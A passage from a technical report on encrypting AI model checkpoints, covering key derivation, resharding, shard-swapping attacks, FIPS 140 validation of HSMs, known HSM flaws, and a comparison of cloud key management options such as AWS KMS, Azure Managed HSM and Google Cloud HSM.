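If the server derived a subkey from the tensor name without the checkpoint identifier, it would get the same subkey at every save that used the same data key. Software that numbers its nonces from zero for each file would then encrypt two versions of a tensor with the same key and nonce. Adding a random value to the derivation prevents this even if someone reuses an identifier by mistake. For example, in Zoom's *C.2. Decryption*, software hashes a 32-byte key with a random nonce to get 64 bytes. The first half is the one-time encryption key,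 and the second half is stored with the file as a key commitment.

Derived keys can't replace separately wrapped keys when callers need different permissions. The KMS controls access only to the parent key, so a caller who may unwrap it can derive every subkey. A coordinator could hold the parent key and give each machine only the subkeys it needs, but the coordinator would then enforce the permissions instead of the KMS. Deleting a subkey isn't permanent either, because anyone who still has the parent key and the public inputs can derive it again.

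### Resharding

Training jobs often load a checkpoint on a different number of machines than saved it. Rearranging the saved pieces to fit is called resharding. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this at ByteDance. In one example, eight workers save a checkpoint and six load it when training resumes, perhaps because engineers have removed faulty machines.

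If the eight files are equal in size and the six workers divide the data in order, each worker needs a sixth of the checkpoint. The first worker needs all of file 1 and a third of file 2. The second needs the rest of file 2 and two-thirds of file 3. Every worker needs data from two files, so the six workers make 12 calls to unwrap keys. Each worker can then decrypt a quarter of the checkpoint, although it needs only a sixth.

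Other changes are worse. If each of the eight workers saved complete layers, but each of the six new ones will hold a slice of every matrix, every new worker needs data from all eight files and therefore all eight keys. NVIDIA notes that some checkpoint software loads every file containing part of a tensor and joins the fragments.

Resharding conflicts with giving each machine a key that only it may unwrap. If the developer ties each key to the machine that wrote the shard, removing two faulty machines leaves two shards that nobody can open. The developer could instead give the whole training job permission to unwrap the keys. Resharding then works, but an intruder on any worker can unwrap every key in the checkpoint.

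Resharding is routine. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases on ByteDance's platform when training resumed, 13,080 when a model moved to another stage of training, and 19,844 when engineers evaluated a model, or about 190 a day in total. ByteCheckpoint stores checkpoints in a form that doesn't depend on how many workers saved them. The same principle suits keys, because a key for the whole checkpoint, or for a named tensor, remains usable when the number of workers changes.

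ByteDance's engineers previously resharded each checkpoint with a separate job that downloaded the files, rearranged them and uploaded a new set. This took an average of 31 minutes when training resumed and about 10 minutes for an evaluation. A job like this handles unencrypted weights and leaves another copy in storage, which the developer has to encrypt and eventually delete. ByteCheckpoint reshards while loading, so it doesn't create the extra copy.

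Since more than half of the cases were evaluations, it is still useful to encrypt a model's weights and optimizer state under separate keys. Evaluation requires only the weights, so a developer can give evaluation jobs only the key to those. A thief who breaks into an evaluation job could still steal the model, but wouldn't get the optimizer's running averages, which are needed to resume training exactly where it stopped.

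### Shards from different training steps

Suppose a training run saves one checkpoint at step 10,000 and another at step 11,000, each split into 160 files with one key per file. An attacker who can write to the storage bucket replaces file 37 of the newer checkpoint, and the wrapped key beside it, with the older versions. The KMS unwraps the old key, the authentication tags match, and the tensors have the right names and shapes, so the loading software assembles a model that mixes weights from the two steps.

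The Update Framework, a system for protecting software updates, calls this a mix-and-match attack. It could make a model less accurate or disrupt a training run that resumes from the mixture, but it doesn't reveal any weights. The same mixing can happen by accident if a job crashes while overwriting an old checkpoint, leaving some old files and some new ones.

Using a separate key for each file makes this attack easier, because the attacker can move a file and its key together. If each checkpoint has one data key, and the loading software unwraps it once for all 160 files, a file from an older checkpoint fails to decrypt. The attacker could still swap two files within a checkpoint. Deriving a subkey for each file from the checkpoint's key and the file's name prevents that too, and needs only one call to the KMS. For most private models, this is better than using 160 independent keys.

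Signing each file, as CryptoTensors does, doesn't solve the problem by itself. The older file also has a valid signature, and a signature over one file's header can't show which other files belong with it.

Associated data can link each encrypted piece to the checkpoint it belongs to and its place there. Apache Parquet builds associated data in two parts for each piece of a table that it encrypts with AES-GCM. The user supplies the first part, such as "employees_23May2018.part0", to identify the table, date and partition. The software generates the second part, which contains a random file identifier and the piece's position. A checkpoint could use a label such as "flagship, step 11,000, file 37 of 160".

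As with an encryption context, the program reading a file has to know which label to expect. Parquet normally stores the user-supplied part of the label in the file, so a program that doesn't check it will also accept an older file. The program also has to check that all the files are present. The label has no user-supplied part unless the writer sets one, so by default Parquet doesn't protect against the replacement of whole files.

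The other approach is a signed manifest, which lists every file in the checkpoint with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format, developed with help from engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. One signature covers the whole list, so if someone replaces file 37, its hash won't match the one in the manifest. An attacker could still restore an old checkpoint with its manifest, unless the loading software checks for the expected training step.

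A developer also has to choose whether to hash the files before or after encryption. Anyone can check the hashes of encrypted files without a key, but AES-GCM allows an attacker to prepare a file that decrypts to different weights under a second key. If the manifest uses these hashes, it should also list the wrapped keys, and the developer has to sign it again after re-wrapping them. Hashes of the unencrypted files don't have this problem, but only a machine that can decrypt the weights can check them.

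Manifests suit finished models, which servers usually load in full. They are less convenient for resharding, where a worker may read a third of a file and can't verify the file's hash without reading the rest. Associated data works better there, because the worker can check the label on each segment it reads.

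## What a hardware security module does and what FIPS 140 validation tests

Anyone who obtains the root key can unwrap all of a checkpoint's data keys, so the HSM's main purpose is to keep the root key from leaving the device in readable form. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024) describes in detail the HSM that AWS's KMS uses. Customers can't reach this HSM directly, so the KMS sends it commands for them.

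### Inside AWS's HSM

To create a root key, the HSM generates random bits and encrypts them under a domain key shared by a group of HSMs. It returns the encrypted root key to the KMS, which must send it back with every command that uses it. The root key therefore leaves the HSM, but only in a form that HSMs in the same group can decrypt. Customers treat the root key as the top of their hierarchy, but AWS's domain key is one layer above it.

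When a training server asks the KMS for a data key, the HSM takes part as follows:

1. One of the KMS's front-end machines sends the HSM a signed command, along with the encrypted root key.
2. The HSM checks the signature and decrypts the root key with the domain key.
3. It generates the data key and wraps it with a key derived from the root key.
4. It returns this wrapped copy and a second copy, encrypted under a session key that it shares with the front-end machine.

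The front-end machine can decrypt the second copy, which supports Trail of Bits' view that the data key is briefly readable on an AWS machine outside the HSM.

The HSM accepts signed commands from three kinds of operator: front-end machines acting for customers, internal machines acting for administrators, and authorised AWS employees. AWS states that the chance of guessing a valid signature is 2⁻¹¹², while the standard requires only that it be less than one in a million. AWS can also configure a command so that several operators must sign it. Customers are not operators themselves. The HSM checks that a customer's command came from AWS's front end, and software outside the HSM decides whether the customer had permission to make the request.

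The HSM resists physical theft better than any other attack. According to NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024), it keeps keys only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and erases them as soon as it detects tampering. A thief who removes the appliance from a data centre should therefore find no keys in it. The HSM also executes unsigned wipe commands, so an attacker on AWS's internal network might be able to erase an HSM but not read its keys. Erasing one device does little harm if others in the group still hold the domain key.

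Copying a root key to an HSM elsewhere starts with the receiving HSM, which creates a temporary key pair and signs the public half. The sending HSM creates its own pair. Each device then uses Diffie–Hellman to combine its own private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret. The sender encrypts the root key under a key derived from that secret, so nobody who handles the copy on the way can read it. The receiver decrypts the root key inside its own case and encrypts it again under its own domain key.

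### What each FIPS 140-3 level adds

Customers can't open an HSM to check any of this, so they rely on outside testing. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run a validation programme together. An independent, accredited laboratory tests the module, and the programme reviews its report before issuing a certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains that FIPS 140-3 takes its technical requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

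The standard has four levels. The table draws on a summary by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory.

| Level | Operators | Physical protection | Keys that people enter or export by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate roles | Ordinary production-grade parts | May be readable |
| 2 | Must prove their role or identity | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | May be readable |
| 3 | Must prove their individual identity | Strong case or coating; the module detects and responds when someone opens it | Must be encrypted, sent through a trusted channel or split among several people |
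| 4 | Must use more than one factor, such as a card and a password | A surrounding envelope that detects tampering; defences against induced faults and abnormal conditions such as extreme heat | Same as Level 3 |

The levels also set rules for how vendors develop a module. At Level 3 and above, vendors must test the module's low-level components as well as its functions. At Level 4, they must also document what must be true when each component starts and what will be true when it finishes.

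AES with a 256-bit key is the same algorithm at Level 1 and Level 4. The higher levels mostly add protection against people who can touch or operate the device, which is valuable for a root key in a shared data centre. This doesn't stop someone who logs in to a model server over the internet and requests a data key from the KMS.

Even at Level 3, validation may not test resistance to some attacks. The certificates for AWS's HSM and a widely used Marvell HSM both mark non-invasive security as not applicable. This area covers side-channel attacks, which infer a key from a device's power use, radio emissions or timing. The modules may have defences against such attacks, but their certificates provide no evidence of them.

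### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to exact hardware and firmware versions, which for AWS's HSM are hardware 3.0 and firmware 1.8.104. NIST's *Certificate #4703*, for Marvell's LS2 HSMs, lists four hardware versions, one main firmware version and two versions of the bootloader, the program that starts the device. In late November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers modules in laboratories, showed separate tests of AWS firmware 2.4.0 on hardware 3.0 and 4.0.

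The Marvell certificate is valid only if the customer sets up the HSM as its security policy specifies and runs it in approved mode, which excludes algorithms that NIST hasn't approved. AWS's HSM runs only in approved mode, but customers can turn the mode off in other products. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a security blog post, repeats an estimate by a vendor's sales engineer that over 90% of buyers do so. The figure is anecdotal, but a developer who operates an HSM can easily check the setting.

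| Certificate | Module | Level | Sunset date | Services reported to use the product line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #4884 | AWS KMS HSM | 3, interim | 17 November 2026 | AWS KMS |
| #4703 | Marvell LS2 HSM family | 3 | 5 June 2029 | Azure Key Vault, Azure Managed HSM, AWS CloudHSM |

The last column comes from sources other than NIST, which certifies products but not the cloud services built on them. In a Marvell announcement, a Microsoft executive says that both Azure services run on Marvell's LiquidSecurity HSMs. The consultancy Encryption Consulting says that the newer version of CloudHSM, AWS's service for renting dedicated HSMs, uses the same hardware family. ABI Research's *Marvell Releases LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* reports that Google Cloud's HSM service and AWS's KMS use the first generation of that family. The claim about KMS conflicts with NIST's certificate for a device made by AWS,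 so a customer shouldn't rely on the report alone. Customers should ask each provider for the HSM's certificate number and the firmware version it runs.

AWS's certificate is an interim one. NIST introduced interim validation in 2024 to clear a long queue. These certificates last two years instead of five, and atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* says they offer less assurance because the review was less rigorous. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* says a vendor can extend an interim certificate to five years by submitting an update. On 30 November, 13 days after the sunset date in the table, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included three submissions for AWS's KMS HSM. A developer whose contract requires an active certificate should check the current status in NIST's database.

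### The library that encrypts the weights

The HSM's certificate covers creating and wrapping a 32-byte data key. A software library on an ordinary server encrypts the 800 GB of weights, and that library needs its own validation, usually at Level 1. AWS's cryptographic library, AWS-LC, received its FIPS 140-3 certificate at that level, according to the AWS Security Blog. The Go Cryptographic Module, which provides encryption for Go programs, is also at Level 1. NIST lists AES-GCM among the Go module's approved algorithms and marks physical security as not applicable.

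Level 1 is no sign of a badly written library. In atsec's summary, the rules for software on an ordinary, modifiable operating system stop at Level 2, so a library can't match an HSM's Level 3. But a company that says Level 3 hardware protects its checkpoints is describing the protection of the root key. Different validations, or none, apply to each step of saving a checkpoint:

| Step | Where it happens | Validation that applies |
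|---|---|---|
| Generate and wrap the data key | HSM | The HSM's, usually Level 3 |
| Decide whether the caller may have the key | KMS software | None under the HSM's certificate |
| Encrypt the weights | Library on the server | The library's, usually Level 1 |
| Hold the readable key and weights | Server memory | None |

The Go module's certificate has a caveat that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside the module. In envelope encryption every data key comes from outside, so the developer depends on the HSM's certificate for the quality of the key and on the Go module's certificate for the quality of the encryption. The certificate for AWS's HSM has the same caveat, which applies to root keys that customers generate elsewhere and import.

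It can be hard to find out which library encrypts a checkpoint. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, points out that one program may contain several copies of OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, each used by a different component. Updating the server's copy doesn't change the copies built into the program. The certificate covers only the operating systems that the laboratory tested. Moving a validated library to a different container image may take it outside the tested configuration, even if NIST's rules let the vendor or user vouch for it there.

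Some checkpoint software can't meet the standard in any configuration. CoreWeave's Tensorizer, for example, uses XSalsa20-Poly1305, which isn't an approved algorithm. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says that US federal agencies must treat data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. This is a compliance rule and doesn't mean that a thief could read the file.

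### The end of FIPS 140-2

On 21 September 2026, Ivezic reported in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that the remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, had moved to NIST's historical list that day. Some had moved earlier, including the certificate for the older type of CloudHSM, which moved in January, according to Encryption Consulting.

Federal agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems and may buy more for those systems, but they shouldn't put them in new ones. An agency with an archive of encrypted models can therefore keep its FIPS 140-2 HSM, but a new training cluster needs a module with an active certificate. Historical status doesn't mean that anyone found a flaw in the module, and it doesn't affect the encrypted files, so checkpoints don't have to be re-encrypted. If NIST revokes a certificate, however, agencies must stop using the module.

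Other bodies can be stricter. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026) counts only active modules as current under its voting system guidelines. The commission reasoned that without a recent review there is no guarantee that a module still performs as it should. It issued separate temporary guidance for the transition.

The backlog of replacement modules awaiting approval is a problem for cloud companies that sell to the US government. In July, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. By the end of November, NIST's lists had 181 under review and 226 in laboratories. FedRAMP lets a company switch to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on a historical module, or adopt a replacement before NIST approves it. The company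 must record either of the last two choices as an open vulnerability.

### Few validated modules have post-quantum algorithms

The government's warning of 2 December gave developers a reason to replace older public-key methods quickly, but few validated modules support the newer ones. Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026. Only 23 of them, 17 for software and six for HSMs, covered ML-KEM, NIST's new method for setting up shared keys, or ML-DSA, its new signature method. One such HSM is the Thales Luna T7, whose certificate covers both methods, according to ExecutiveBiz.

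Neither certificate in the table of cloud modules lists ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which matters mainly when a root key is transferred. The AWS firmware on certificate #4884 uses RSA to import root keys and elliptic curves to copy them between HSMs, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. A recorded transfer therefore carries the same long-term risk as a recorded KMS reply, but could expose every data key under that root key.

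Validation takes time. OpenSSL released software with both new methods in April 2025 and received the certificate for its validated component about 19 months later, in November 2026. Vendors then have to build that component into their products and test it.

### Flaws in validated devices

Laboratories have approved modules that later turned out to have serious flaws. 808bits collects several cases:

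- **ROCA (2017).** Chips from Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden structure, which made it practical to work out some private keys from the public ones. The chips had been on sale since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 certificates. Estonia suspended its national identity cards because of the flaw.
- **YubiKey FIPS (2019).** Self-tests required for validation left predictable data in a buffer that should have held random numbers. The flaw weakened some signing keys. It affected only the FIPS models, and the ordinary consumer versions were safe.
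- **EUCLEAK (2024).** Researchers found that they could extract signing keys from Infineon chips by measuring electromagnetic emissions. The affected products included a small validated HSM, the YubiHSM 2 FIPS. The flaw had survived about 80 high-level security evaluations over 14 years.

All three concerned public-key methods in chips or small devices, and none would have exposed an AES root key in a cloud provider's HSM. They do show that a laboratory can miss a flaw in the functions it examines, such as key generation. EUCLEAK is also a side-channel attack, an area that AWS's and Marvell's certificates mark as not applicable.

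Vendors often responded by replacing hardware. Yubico couldn't update the firmware on devices already sold, so it sent out new ones. In 2019 it had corrected firmware ready but had to wait for NIST to certify it before shipping replacements. Validation can therefore delay a repair. If a vendor fixes a flaw immediately, the fixed version may lose its validated status, and customers whose contracts require a certificate may prefer to keep the flawed version.

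Protzenko and Spitters (2024) argue that several FIPS requirements, including code reviews and the power-up self-tests that caused the YubiKey flaw, provide little or no benefit. They say these rules make it harder to certify modern libraries that their developers have mathematically proved correct. If they are right, the rules make it harder to use better software to encrypt the weights.

Firmware outside the tested module is another weak point. In July 2026, Hurst discussed newly discovered flaws in U-Boot, a common bootloader, in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*. The flaws were in the code that reads a firmware image before and during the signature check, not in the cryptography. Marvell's certificate names a version of U-Boot but doesn't show whether the flaws affect that version. Vendors rarely publish HSM firmware, so customers have to ask them whether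 it is affected. Hurst advises Binarly, the company that found the flaws, and disclosed this in the post.

### Permitted commands that revealed keys

An HSM can also leak a key even if its cryptography has no errors. PKCS#11 is a standard set of commands that programs use to operate HSMs and smaller security devices. In the early 2000s, researchers showed that an attacker could sometimes combine permitted commands to extract a key that the device was supposed to protect.

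In the best-known case, the device allowed the same key to wrap other keys and to decrypt data. A program could use that key to wrap a protected key, then submit the resulting ciphertext as ordinary data to decrypt, and the device would return the protected key in plaintext. Each command worked as designed, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

Vendors responded by blocking dangerous combinations, for example refusing to let one key both wrap and decrypt. Later versions of the standard let an administrator mark wrapping keys as trusted and require that a protected key be wrapped only under those. Customers of AWS's KMS can't send such commands to its HSMs, but a developer who runs a dedicated HSM can, and should therefore give each key a single purpose.

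### Validation as a minimum standard

Even the critics don't recommend buying unvalidated HSMs. 808bits says the programme drove a generation of fraudulent cryptographic products off the market, and still considers validation a sensible condition of purchase. Unmitigated Risk treats a certificate as a starting point that helps customers decide what to ask the vendor.

That is a reasonable position for checkpoints. A developer can't inspect an HSM's circuits or firmware, and a Level 3 certificate means a laboratory has tested the device's tamper response, operator authentication and key handling. But most developers would gain little by moving a root key from a Level 3 device to a Level 4 one, and would probably protect the weights better by spending the money on their model servers.

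### Who must use validated modules

US law requires federal agencies to protect their information, and NIST requires them to use validated modules when they protect it with cryptography. Cloud companies face the same requirement when they sell to those agencies. Marvell says many financial institutions also require FIPS 140-3 certification.

Laws written for AI developers are newer and, so far, more general. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says the act requires large frontier developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access to model weights. Its summary of that duty does not mention HSMs or FIPS 140. For now, a private developer is more likely to need a validated module because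 a government customer or a bank asks for one than because an AI law requires it.

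## Shared cloud key services and dedicated modules

A developer can keep its root key in HSMs that the cloud provider shares among all customers in the region, in rented HSMs that nobody else uses, or in its own building, with the cloud sending requests there. These options can use the same certified HSM model, but they differ in who maintains the HSM, who can change a key's permissions and who repairs the service after a failure. The choice has less effect on who can read the weights, particularly when the company that holds the root key also owns the servers that run the model.

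### How AWS keeps customers' keys apart

AWS stores root keys outside its HSMs, encrypted under domain keys. According to AWS's *Domains and domain state*, the HSMs in a domain are all in one region and share these keys. When a request arrives, an HSM decrypts the root key and holds it in memory for a few milliseconds, according to AWS. Any HSM in the domain can load any root key, so AWS can replace a broken device without moving keys.

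Connections between the KMS's front-end machines and its HSMs work similarly. In AWS's *Internal communication security*, a front-end machine and an HSM use Diffie–Hellman to agree on a temporary key. The HSM then creates a session key and returns two encrypted copies of it. The machine decrypts one copy with the temporary key. It attaches the other copy, which only the domain's HSMs can decrypt, to each later command, so it can send commands to any HSM in the domain without negotiating a new key.

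Separation between customers therefore depends mainly on the software that checks permissions, and the HSMs add little to it. A flaw in that software could let one customer use another's root key. A stolen domain key would be worse, because a thief who also had a copy of AWS's key storage could decrypt every root key in the domain.

AWS replaces the active domain key every day and re-encrypts the root keys under the new one. The root keys themselves don't change, so a thief could still match an old domain key with an old copy of the storage. Getting a domain key is the hard part, because HSMs export domain keys only in encrypted form, for other HSMs on the domain's list of members. Changing that list takes three steps:

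1. Several AWS operators sign a command. Each has a hardware token that holds a signing key, according to AWS.
2. An HSM checks the signatures against the domain's rules. It then produces a new member list, along with the domain keys encrypted for each HSM on it.
3. A second command tells each HSM to adopt the new list.

No single operator can add an HSM this way, but a large enough group of dishonest operators might add one of their own. Customers therefore still depend on how AWS selects and supervises its operators.

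AWS says that the account that creates a root key has exclusive control over its access policy. But the consultancy Trail of Bits points out that customers who lock themselves out of a key can ask AWS support to restore the default policy, and it doesn't know how AWS checks who is asking. A developer who writes a very strict policy for a flagship model's root key should therefore treat that policy as hard to change, but not permanent.

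### Google's shared service

Google Cloud's shared HSM service works the same way but adds a layer of wrapping. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture* explains that an HSM wraps each customer's key under a regional key that stays inside the HSMs. The KMS software then wraps the result again before storing it. Someone who stole the software's keys could remove only this outer layer and would still need one of Google's HSMs to unwrap the customer's key.

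Google gives customers some evidence that the root key is in a genuine HSM and that nobody can export it. When an HSM creates a key, it signs a statement about the key's properties. A developer can check the signature using certificates from both Google and the HSM's manufacturer.

The two providers also differ in who writes the HSM's firmware. Google uses HSMs from Marvell and says they accept only firmware that Marvell has signed, so Google's staff can't install a version that leaks keys. AWS makes its own HSM, so its customers trust one company to both build and run the device.

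For a developer who uses server-side encryption, a more practical difference is whose permission the KMS checks. With S3, it checks the permissions of the person reading the file, but in Google's service it checks only the storage service's account. An employee who can read a Google bucket can therefore download decrypted weights without any permission on the key. The developer has to protect the bucket or encrypt the checkpoint before uploading it.

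### Dedicated HSMs inside the cloud

AWS, Microsoft and Google each rent out HSMs, or isolated partitions of them, that serve a single customer. The providers differ in how they split the work of running these HSMs with the customer.

With an AWS CloudHSM key store, the KMS forwards each request to a cluster of HSMs that the customer owns and manages in AWS's data centres. AWS warns in *Key stores* that it can see little of a customer's cluster, which limits its ability to fix problems. Customers also lose some features of the shared service, including automatic key rotation and multi-region keys. The unencrypted data key still passes through the KMS on its way to the model server.

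Microsoft automates much more in Azure Managed HSM, which gives each customer three HSM partitions on servers in different racks. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes how software in an Intel SGX enclave handles the connection to the customer, checks permissions and holds the partition's login details. The enclave is a protected area of memory that even the server's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read. Unlike AWS's design, Microsoft's keeps unencrypted data keys away from ordinary front-end machines.

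If one of the three servers fails, Microsoft's control software starts a replacement. The replacement must prove what code it is running before the surviving enclaves share their secrets with it. The customer needs to help only if all three servers are lost, by supplying an encrypted recovery file and enough of the private keys that protect it.

The enclave protects against Microsoft's data centre staff, but Microsoft still writes and signs the code inside it. The enclaves verify one another by that signature. Someone who could sign malicious code as the Managed HSM team and run it on the right servers could probably obtain the secrets. Customers must therefore trust Microsoft's signing process and Intel's processors.

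Developers also have to watch their own administrators. Microsoft says that a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft account system, can take control of the HSM and change who may use its keys. The role doesn't let anyone extract a root key, but an administrator could grant themselves permission to unwrap data keys, which is enough to decrypt a checkpoint. The risk grows with each person who holds the role.

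Google's single-tenant service puts more emphasis on quorum approval. The customer's administrators create signing keys outside Google and decide how many administrators must approve each change. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* gives the example of three out of five. A proposed change expires after 24 hours if nobody carries it out. The administrators can also vote to disable the instance, which revokes Google's access to the partitions and stops all of the instance's keys from working. They must renew the instance at least every 120 days, or it disables itself.

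The quorum protects the instance but not each use of a key. Once developers have created a root key, any server with the right permission can unwrap data keys without further approval. An intruder on a model server could therefore unwrap them as easily as in the shared service.

Google also hosts HSMs that customers buy and configure themselves. The customer ships the devices to a Google data centre, where Google supplies space, power and a network connection. The customer controls the software and has to call the HSM's vendor when something goes wrong.

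### Root keys outside the cloud

A developer can also keep the root key in its own building, or with another company, and still use it with the cloud's storage services. AWS calls this an external key store. The KMS can't contact the outside key manager directly, so the customer has to run a proxy, a program that translates the KMS's requests into commands for a particular HSM. Based on AWS's *External key stores*, a request for a new data key goes like this:

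1. The KMS generates the data key and encrypts it with key material of its own.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the customer's proxy.
3. The proxy passes it to the external key manager, which encrypts it a second time with the external root key.
4. The KMS returns the readable data key and the doubly encrypted copy to the training server.

Neither AWS nor the customer can decrypt the stored copy alone. The customer can cut off AWS's access by disconnecting the proxy, although services that have already cached a data key can use it until the cache expires. But a customer who loses access to its AWS account can't open the checkpoints, even if it still has the external root key. AWS also still handles the unencrypted data key in steps 1 and 4, while the customer's own HSM receives only an encrypted version.

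Microsoft offers something similar for Managed HSM. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* says the feature is meant to satisfy rules that require keys to be outside the cloud, not to make keys more secure. Customers have to ask Microsoft to turn it on.

In its guidance on the general design, Microsoft lists several ways an external key can be easier to attack than one in the cloud:

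- **The proxy is a new target.** It holds the login details for the HSM and may have permission to use every key there. In designs without AWS's double encryption, it also handles readable data keys.
- **The HSM has to answer at any hour.** The developer can't require an employee to insert a smart card each time a server loads a model.
- **The HSM may not know who is asking.** It receives the request from the cloud's KMS, and may have to take the KMS's word that the original caller had permission.
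- **Backups may be badly separated.** The same staff often look after both an HSM's encrypted backups and the key that opens them.

These problems are real, though Microsoft has a reason to stress them because it sells the alternative. A developer can check its own design for each one.

Distance from the cloud slows each request, but checkpoints don't need many. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less. At 35 milliseconds, a server that unwrapped the example model's 160 file keys one after another would wait about 5.6 seconds in total. Sending the requests in parallel could shorten the wait.

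The developer can also bypass the cloud's KMS entirely. Its own software obtains a data key from an HSM on its premises, encrypts the checkpoint, and uploads only ciphertext. If the developer also decrypts the weights on its own servers, the cloud provider never has the data key or the readable weights, a protection that none of the hosted arrangements can match. However, the developer must build what a KMS normally provides, including permission checks, logs and spare HSMs. It must also send data keys into the cloud to run the model there.

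### An HSM in every server

Microsoft is also moving HSMs closer to the weights. According to Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency*, the company builds a chip called the Azure Integrated HSM into every new Azure server. TechRadar's *A hardware security module designed for the cloud* explains that each workload gets its own isolated partition in the chip. The workload can use keys through the chip but can't read them. Central services such as Managed HSM still manage keys and set policy.

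In every arrangement above, an intruder on a model server can steal the data keys from its memory. Microsoft designed the chip to keep the keys out of the server's memory, even while they are in use. An intruder could still use the chip to decrypt files while controlling the server, but couldn't copy the keys.

The intruder could also copy the decrypted weights, which the chip doesn't protect. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the chip's decryption speed, so a developer would need to test it before using the chip to load an 800 GB checkpoint. If the chip were too slow, the server would have to unwrap the data key into memory as before, and the chip would protect only the wrapping key.

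Unlike most HSM vendors, Microsoft has published its firmware, along with an independent audit report. It announced the plan at a European summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, and promised to release the driver and other software too. Russinovich and Dighe (2026) wrote about the subject again on 13 October in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*. Two days later, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle announced a working group to write an open specification for HSMs inside servers, and planned to release a first draft that month (Design & Reuse, *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group to Standardize Data Center*).

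Publishing the firmware lets researchers look for flaws before attackers exploit them. A customer still needs proof that a particular server is running that firmware, which the chip is supposed to provide through attestation. Microsoft also says it engineered the chip to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but this is a design goal, so a customer who needs a validated module should ask for the certificate.

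### Control, speed and cost compared

The table shows who does what in each arrangement. The fourth column omits the server that runs the model. That server needs the unencrypted data key in every arrangement except the last, which is designed to work without it.

| Where the root key is | Who maintains the HSM | Who can change permissions | What else handles readable data keys | Who restores service |
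|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, shared | AWS | Customer, but AWS support can restore the default policy | AWS's front-end machines | AWS |
| Google Cloud, shared | Google, with Marvell's firmware | Customer | Google's KMS servers | Google |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | Customer, in AWS's data centres | As for AWS's shared service, but the customer can lock AWS out | AWS's front-end machines | Customer |
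| Azure Managed HSM | Microsoft | Customer | Microsoft's software in an enclave | Microsoft, unless all three partitions fail |
| Google Cloud, single-tenant | Google, with the customer's approval for changes | Customer | Google's KMS servers | Google, or the customer's quorum if the instance is disabled |
| AWS external key store | Customer | As for AWS's shared service, but the customer's proxy can refuse requests | AWS's front-end machines | Customer |
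| Developer's premises, no cloud KMS | Developer | Developer | The developer's own key software | Developer |
| Chip in each Azure server | Microsoft | Customer, through the central key services | Nothing, by design | Microsoft |

AWS limits a CloudHSM or external key store to 1,800 requests a second, while its shared key service accepts at least five times as many. A busy CloudHSM cluster may reject requests below that limit. The hardware probably isn't the main constraint on cloud HSMs in general, since Marvell says one of its newer cards can perform more than a million operations a second.

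The lower limit is enough for 1,000 replicas that each unwrap one key. But if those replicas download files through S3 without bucket keys, they could generate 16 million requests, which would take about two and a half hours at that limit. AWS therefore tells customers not to use these key stores for high-volume S3 work.

Dedicated HSMs also cost more. An older post on the AWS Security Blog estimates at least $1,000 a month for each CloudHSM device, and a key store needs two, so the minimum is about $24,000 a year. Google charges extra for single-tenant instances. With an external key, AWS charges its usual KMS price and Microsoft its usual Managed HSM price, but the customer also pays for the outside hardware, the proxy and the network. For a company that can afford to train a model with 400 billion parameters, these fees matter less than the need for engineers who can repair an HSM cluster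 at any hour.

### Choosing between shared and dedicated HSMs

Dedicated HSMs appeal most to a developer who worries about the provider or its other customers. A flaw that let one customer of a shared service use another's root key might not affect a dedicated cluster. The developer can also decide who administers the HSM, require several people to approve changes, and cut off the provider's access without having to ask the provider. Some regulators and contracts require a dedicated or external HSM.

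AWS's options expose a root key to different people and different software, so its claim that they are all equally secure goes a little far. AWS also argues that the dedicated options are harder to run, and it is right about reliability. It promises that keys in its shared service will be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but makes no such promise for CloudHSM or external key stores.

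Shared services also expose fewer dangerous commands. Google notes that its KMS offers only a small part of what an HSM can do, so an attacker with a customer's credentials can't wipe a whole HSM, and by default the service waits 30 days before destroying a key. A developer who manages an HSM directly has to block destructive commands, as well as the combinations of PKCS#11 commands that researchers found can reveal keys.

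Importing a root key into AWS's shared service may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to be able to revoke the provider's access. The developer generates the key, keeps a copy elsewhere and can delete AWS's copy immediately. Reimporting the key makes the checkpoints readable again. This keeps the shared service's speed and availability, but AWS's HSMs hold the key until the developer deletes it, and the developer has to guard the outside copy.

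Most developers should probably use the shared service unless a rule forbids it. The most likely thief is someone who has stolen a password or broken into a model server, and a dedicated HSM will unwrap a data key for that person just as the shared service will.

### When one provider holds the keys and runs the model

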